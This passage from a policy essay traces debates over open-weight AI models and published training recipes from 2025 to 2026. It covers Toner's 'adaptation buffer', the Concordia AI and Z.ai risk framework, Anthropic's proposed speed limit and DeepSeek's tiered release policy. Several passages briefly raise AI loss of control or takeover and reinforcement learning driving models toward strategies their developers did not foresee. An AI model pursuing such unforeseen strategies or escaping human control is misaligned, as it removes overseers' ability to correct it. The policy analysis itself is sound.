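Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, complained about the essay. He counted 24 uses of the word "control", all about exports, and no uses of "safe", "safety" or "alignment". Mowshowitz supported the export controls but was disappointed to see a company with Anthropic's origins call for a race. Amodei had argued that AI systems would eventually help build smarter ones, so a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Mowshowitz thought this went only a little further than Amodei's earlier writing, which makes it a change of emphasis.

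### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, answered Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in the spring of 2025 with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that AI is improving at programming and science, that it could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that nobody can reliably stop them at present. But she rejects their conclusion that only strict and permanent limits on access can manage the danger.

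Her objection rests on the difference between watching the most advanced models and stopping novices from making smallpox. A government can do the first by concentrating on the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but for the second it has to control a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. If a capability costs $100 million to reach today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite for computation, reaching it would cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six.

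Toner compares permanent control over AI to controlling uranium in a world where bomb-makers needed less of it every year. Inspectors could start by guarding large stockpiles, but would end up watching anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would also become more invasive and less effective over time.

She doesn't discuss training recipes, but they help bring the cost down. By her reasoning, withholding one recipe could delay a capability but not keep it scarce indefinitely, because other improvements would continue to lower the cost.

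Toner would use the delay to prepare. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies could train the operators of power grids and water systems, put new defensive tools into common software, and plan how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner offers these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

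The buffer and the safety margin can differ in length. The safety margin starts when a dangerous capability first appears at a developer that guards it, but people can start preparing once they can clearly forecast the capability. If evaluators see it coming in January, a closed company reaches it in April and anyone can download it in August, the safety margin is four months, but defenders have had seven months to prepare. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

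She proposes lengthening the buffer through better forecasting, including trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. She also proposes limited friction, such as keeping new models private for a time before others release equivalents. Publishing a recipe may bring the August date forward by helping imitators, but it may also let outsiders make the January forecast sooner by showing them how developers are improving their models. Which effect is larger depends on the method and on whether anyone acts on the forecast.

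Toner sets two limits on her argument. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic or political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". The buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. She also excludes the risk that AI systems take control, since people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Someone who opposes publishing recipes mainly because they speed up the development of such machines can therefore accept everything she writes about terrorists and still oppose publishing them.

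Toner warns that somebody might develop techniques that suddenly turn models already in circulation into much better hackers. Defenders would have almost no buffer, because attackers would already have the models and need only the technique. R1's recipe did something similar for mathematics. A developer that wanted to preserve Toner's buffer would have more reason to delay publishing a cheap post-training method than an expensive method for training from scratch, which few readers could use.

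Toner's essay doesn't mention R1 or say that she had changed her mind, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek influenced her view. She also suggests that public statements exaggerate the disagreement. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they fear AI takeover at least as much as terrorism and want only to delay open releases by a year or two. She thinks they talk about terrorists because takeover sounds eccentric, and that this makes them seem to defend permanent surveillance.

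One reader who agreed with the essay commented that using the best models for defence also takes preparation. Toner makes a similar point against people who think the newest AI will simply beat attackers using older AI. Özcan and colleagues also combine technical safeguards with investment in society's preparedness, although they are writing about open weights. AISI later measured a lag of only four months on short cyber tasks, which is far less than the year or two that some of the people Toner spoke to hoped to gain, and less time than it takes to rebuild a hospital's computer systems.

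### Acceptance and complaints, late 2025

In late 2025 Stephen Casper, who had led the earlier paper on audits, gave a talk in which he called powerful open-weight models "wonderful, terrible and inevitable". "Inevitable" has the most practical consequences, because someone who believes open release can't be prevented will work on making the released models safer instead of trying to stop it. Casper and his colleagues did such work in 2026 with their list of 16 unsolved technical problems. He had argued for outside access to training information before R1, so this looks like a change of emphasis towards managing open models.

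Published recipes may not be inevitable even if open weights are, because a company can release weights to attract users and keep its training method private, as many do. Casper's phrase therefore doesn't settle whether developers should publish recipes, though his complaint about missing details of data filtering shows that he wants them to publish more of their recipes.

MIRI moved in the other direction. It already feared research into more capable training methods and had restrained only itself, but in its November 2025 proposal it asked governments to restrain everyone.

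Other critics objected to what DeepSeek left out. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had tested its models internally for the most serious risks. Unlike American developers, Chinese developers did not publish such findings. The safety section in the Nature supplement dealt mostly with harmful answers and attempts to bypass refusals. Late that year, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without reporting safety tests.

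These complaints don't clearly support or oppose publishing recipes, because a critic could want DeepSeek to explain less about how to train a capable model and more about what the model might do. The International AI Safety Report was also more guarded about openness in 2026 than in 2025, but the experts who wrote it didn't announce a change of mind, and the new wording may reflect different drafting as much as different opinions.

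### China's framework for open weights

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities are close to the best in the world. Casper and others gave feedback on it, and Concordia had discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai. FAR.AI co-hosted the Shanghai workshop.

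Developers of closed models can monitor how customers use them, block accounts and withdraw a product. Developers lose these controls when they publish weights, so Concordia and Z.ai recommend that they treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

They ask four questions about a release:

- Where will people run the model, and under what oversight?
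- Who might misuse it or cause an accident with it?
- What could it enable someone to do?
- How well could society withstand the harm?

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the last determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when the risk exceeds that capacity. The same model could become acceptable after a country improved its defences, which makes Toner's argument about preparation part of a rule for releases.

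Concordia and Z.ai write about the resilience of "the receiving society", but a model posted for download is available to every society at once. A developer that judges by its own country exposes others that are less prepared, while one that judges by the least prepared country may never be able to publish a strong model. The framework also gives no way to score the four answers and combine them, so two companies could assess the same model and reach opposite decisions.

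After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and keep watching for reports of harm. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages or give access to approved researchers first. In the red zone, it suspends release. The example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the public got the weights, delaying them by only two weeks. That experience is useful, but Z.ai also benefits from a standard that its latest release already meets.

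For Z.ai this is a change of emphasis. It continues to support open weights and puts more weight on the testing that comes first.

In the framework, Concordia and Z.ai present recipes mostly as a benefit. They write that the advantages of openness depend on how much a developer shares, and that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. They don't set conditions for publishing a method.

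Their reasoning nevertheless has consequences for methods. They want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it with further training. A company that judged a base model this way in December 2024 might have concluded that outsiders could add little to its reasoning ability. The R1 paper appeared a month later and made such estimates out of date for every capable base model on the internet. The framework tells developers to test again when they change their own post-training methods. But a company that has released its weights can't take them back when someone else publishes a better method, so it has to allow for such advances with a wider safety margin before release.

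The framework's most durable precaution, filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, offers some protection against this. Concordia and Z.ai recommend it because further training can easily undo a model's refusals, but adding knowledge the model never had is much harder. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities that a base model already has, as Yue and colleagues argue, filtering should also limit what an imitator can achieve with a published recipe. But the imitator could still supply the missing information in other ways, such as by connecting the model to a search tool.

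Concordia and Z.ai don't list loss of control among the risks that open release increases, because they see no substantial evidence of an increase. Mowshowitz would disagree. He fears competitive pressure, which tests of a single model wouldn't reveal.

Other Chinese researchers were speaking publicly about control by this time. In an interview for the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Li Xiaojian, the head of Fangcun AI, said that open-weight models give outside researchers more opportunity to scrutinize them, although his company had tested DeepSeek only through the public interface. Dong Yinpeng, its chief scientist, pointed out that reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies its developers didn't foresee. He said that if AI systems help build their successors, supervision may have to cover the development process. Outsiders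 could hardly supervise that process without seeing some of the recipe. Neither man described his opinion as new.

### A speed limit from Anthropic

Amodei's emphasis had shifted a long way by late 2026. In January 2025 he had presented recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as a way for America to turn a short lead into a lasting one. On 30 November 2026 he suggested a speed limit on it, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety measures.

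His concern about China may be unchanged, since someone can support a speed limit for everyone and still want to stay ahead. The proposal would limit how fast companies develop AI but would not by itself prevent them from publishing their methods. It does suggest one reason to care about recipes, because an agreement to slow down is harder to keep if every company can read about a faster method the week after somebody discovers it.

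### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assesses the release of weights separately from the services it runs on its own website and interface. Before publishing weights, it must test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, since people who download the model won't have them.

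The policy has three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each kind of risk. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the Chinese technology site Zhidx.

| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
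| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red line |

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

DeepSeek uses "safety margin" to mean the distance between the estimated risk and the level it won't accept. In the argument over recipes, the term means the length of time defenders have. If DeepSeek published a model on the same day that a closed company first reached that model's level of ability, defenders would have no time, but DeepSeek could still find a comfortable margin if it judged that level to be well short of its red line.

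The tiers also shift when other companies release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the frontier is at 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot publishes weights that score 75 a week earlier, the same DeepSeek model falls into L1. If the closed companies reach 95, a model that scores 80 drops from L3 to L2. Each developer can then reason that its release adds little to what is already available, while the overall danger rises.

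DeepSeek has partly anticipated this, because its assessors must record both a model's cumulative and marginal contributions to a risk. But the analysis against fixed red lines begins only at L2. Published recipes make the problem a little worse because they help other companies surpass the strongest open-weight model, which raises the ceiling of L1.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that it can invite outside experts when necessary, but they don't appear among the regular members. DeepSeek also records the L3 safety margin internally. Outsiders would therefore have to trust the company on the releases where a mistake would matter most. However, DeepSeek had recently commissioned Concordia AI to independently assess a version of V4, and Concordia AI published the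 assessment on 25 November.

Concordia may also have influenced DeepSeek's case for open weights. DeepSeek says open weights speed up research, encourage innovation, increase transparency, keep data under local control and supply adaptable defences that reduce dependence on any single point of failure. The framework by Concordia and Z.ai lists the same benefits in the same order, so one document may be based on the other, or both on a common source.

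The clearest stated change since R1 is that DeepSeek has, for the first time, published conditions under which it would refuse to release weights. The company presents the policy as a way to keep its commitment to open weights, and the conditions leave it plenty of room to continue releasing them. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. If its models' dangerous abilities lag by a similar amount, its releases will mostly fall into L1 and L2.

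The tiers apply to weights and hosted services. For written material, the policy promises a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release, and a technical report where appropriate. It lists the minimum these documents must cover, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the kinds of training data, the known limitations and the test results that supported the decision to release. The list leaves out the training algorithm, the rewards and the settings. DeepSeek could meet it with a report that contained much less that an imitator could use than the R1 paper did.

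DeepSeek also counts publishing technical reports among its precautions for open-weight models, because the reports let outsiders examine its work and help other companies use the models safely. Its position on recipes has therefore hardly changed. If DeepSeek ever withholds the weights of an L3 model, the reported terms would not prevent it from explaining how it trained that model.
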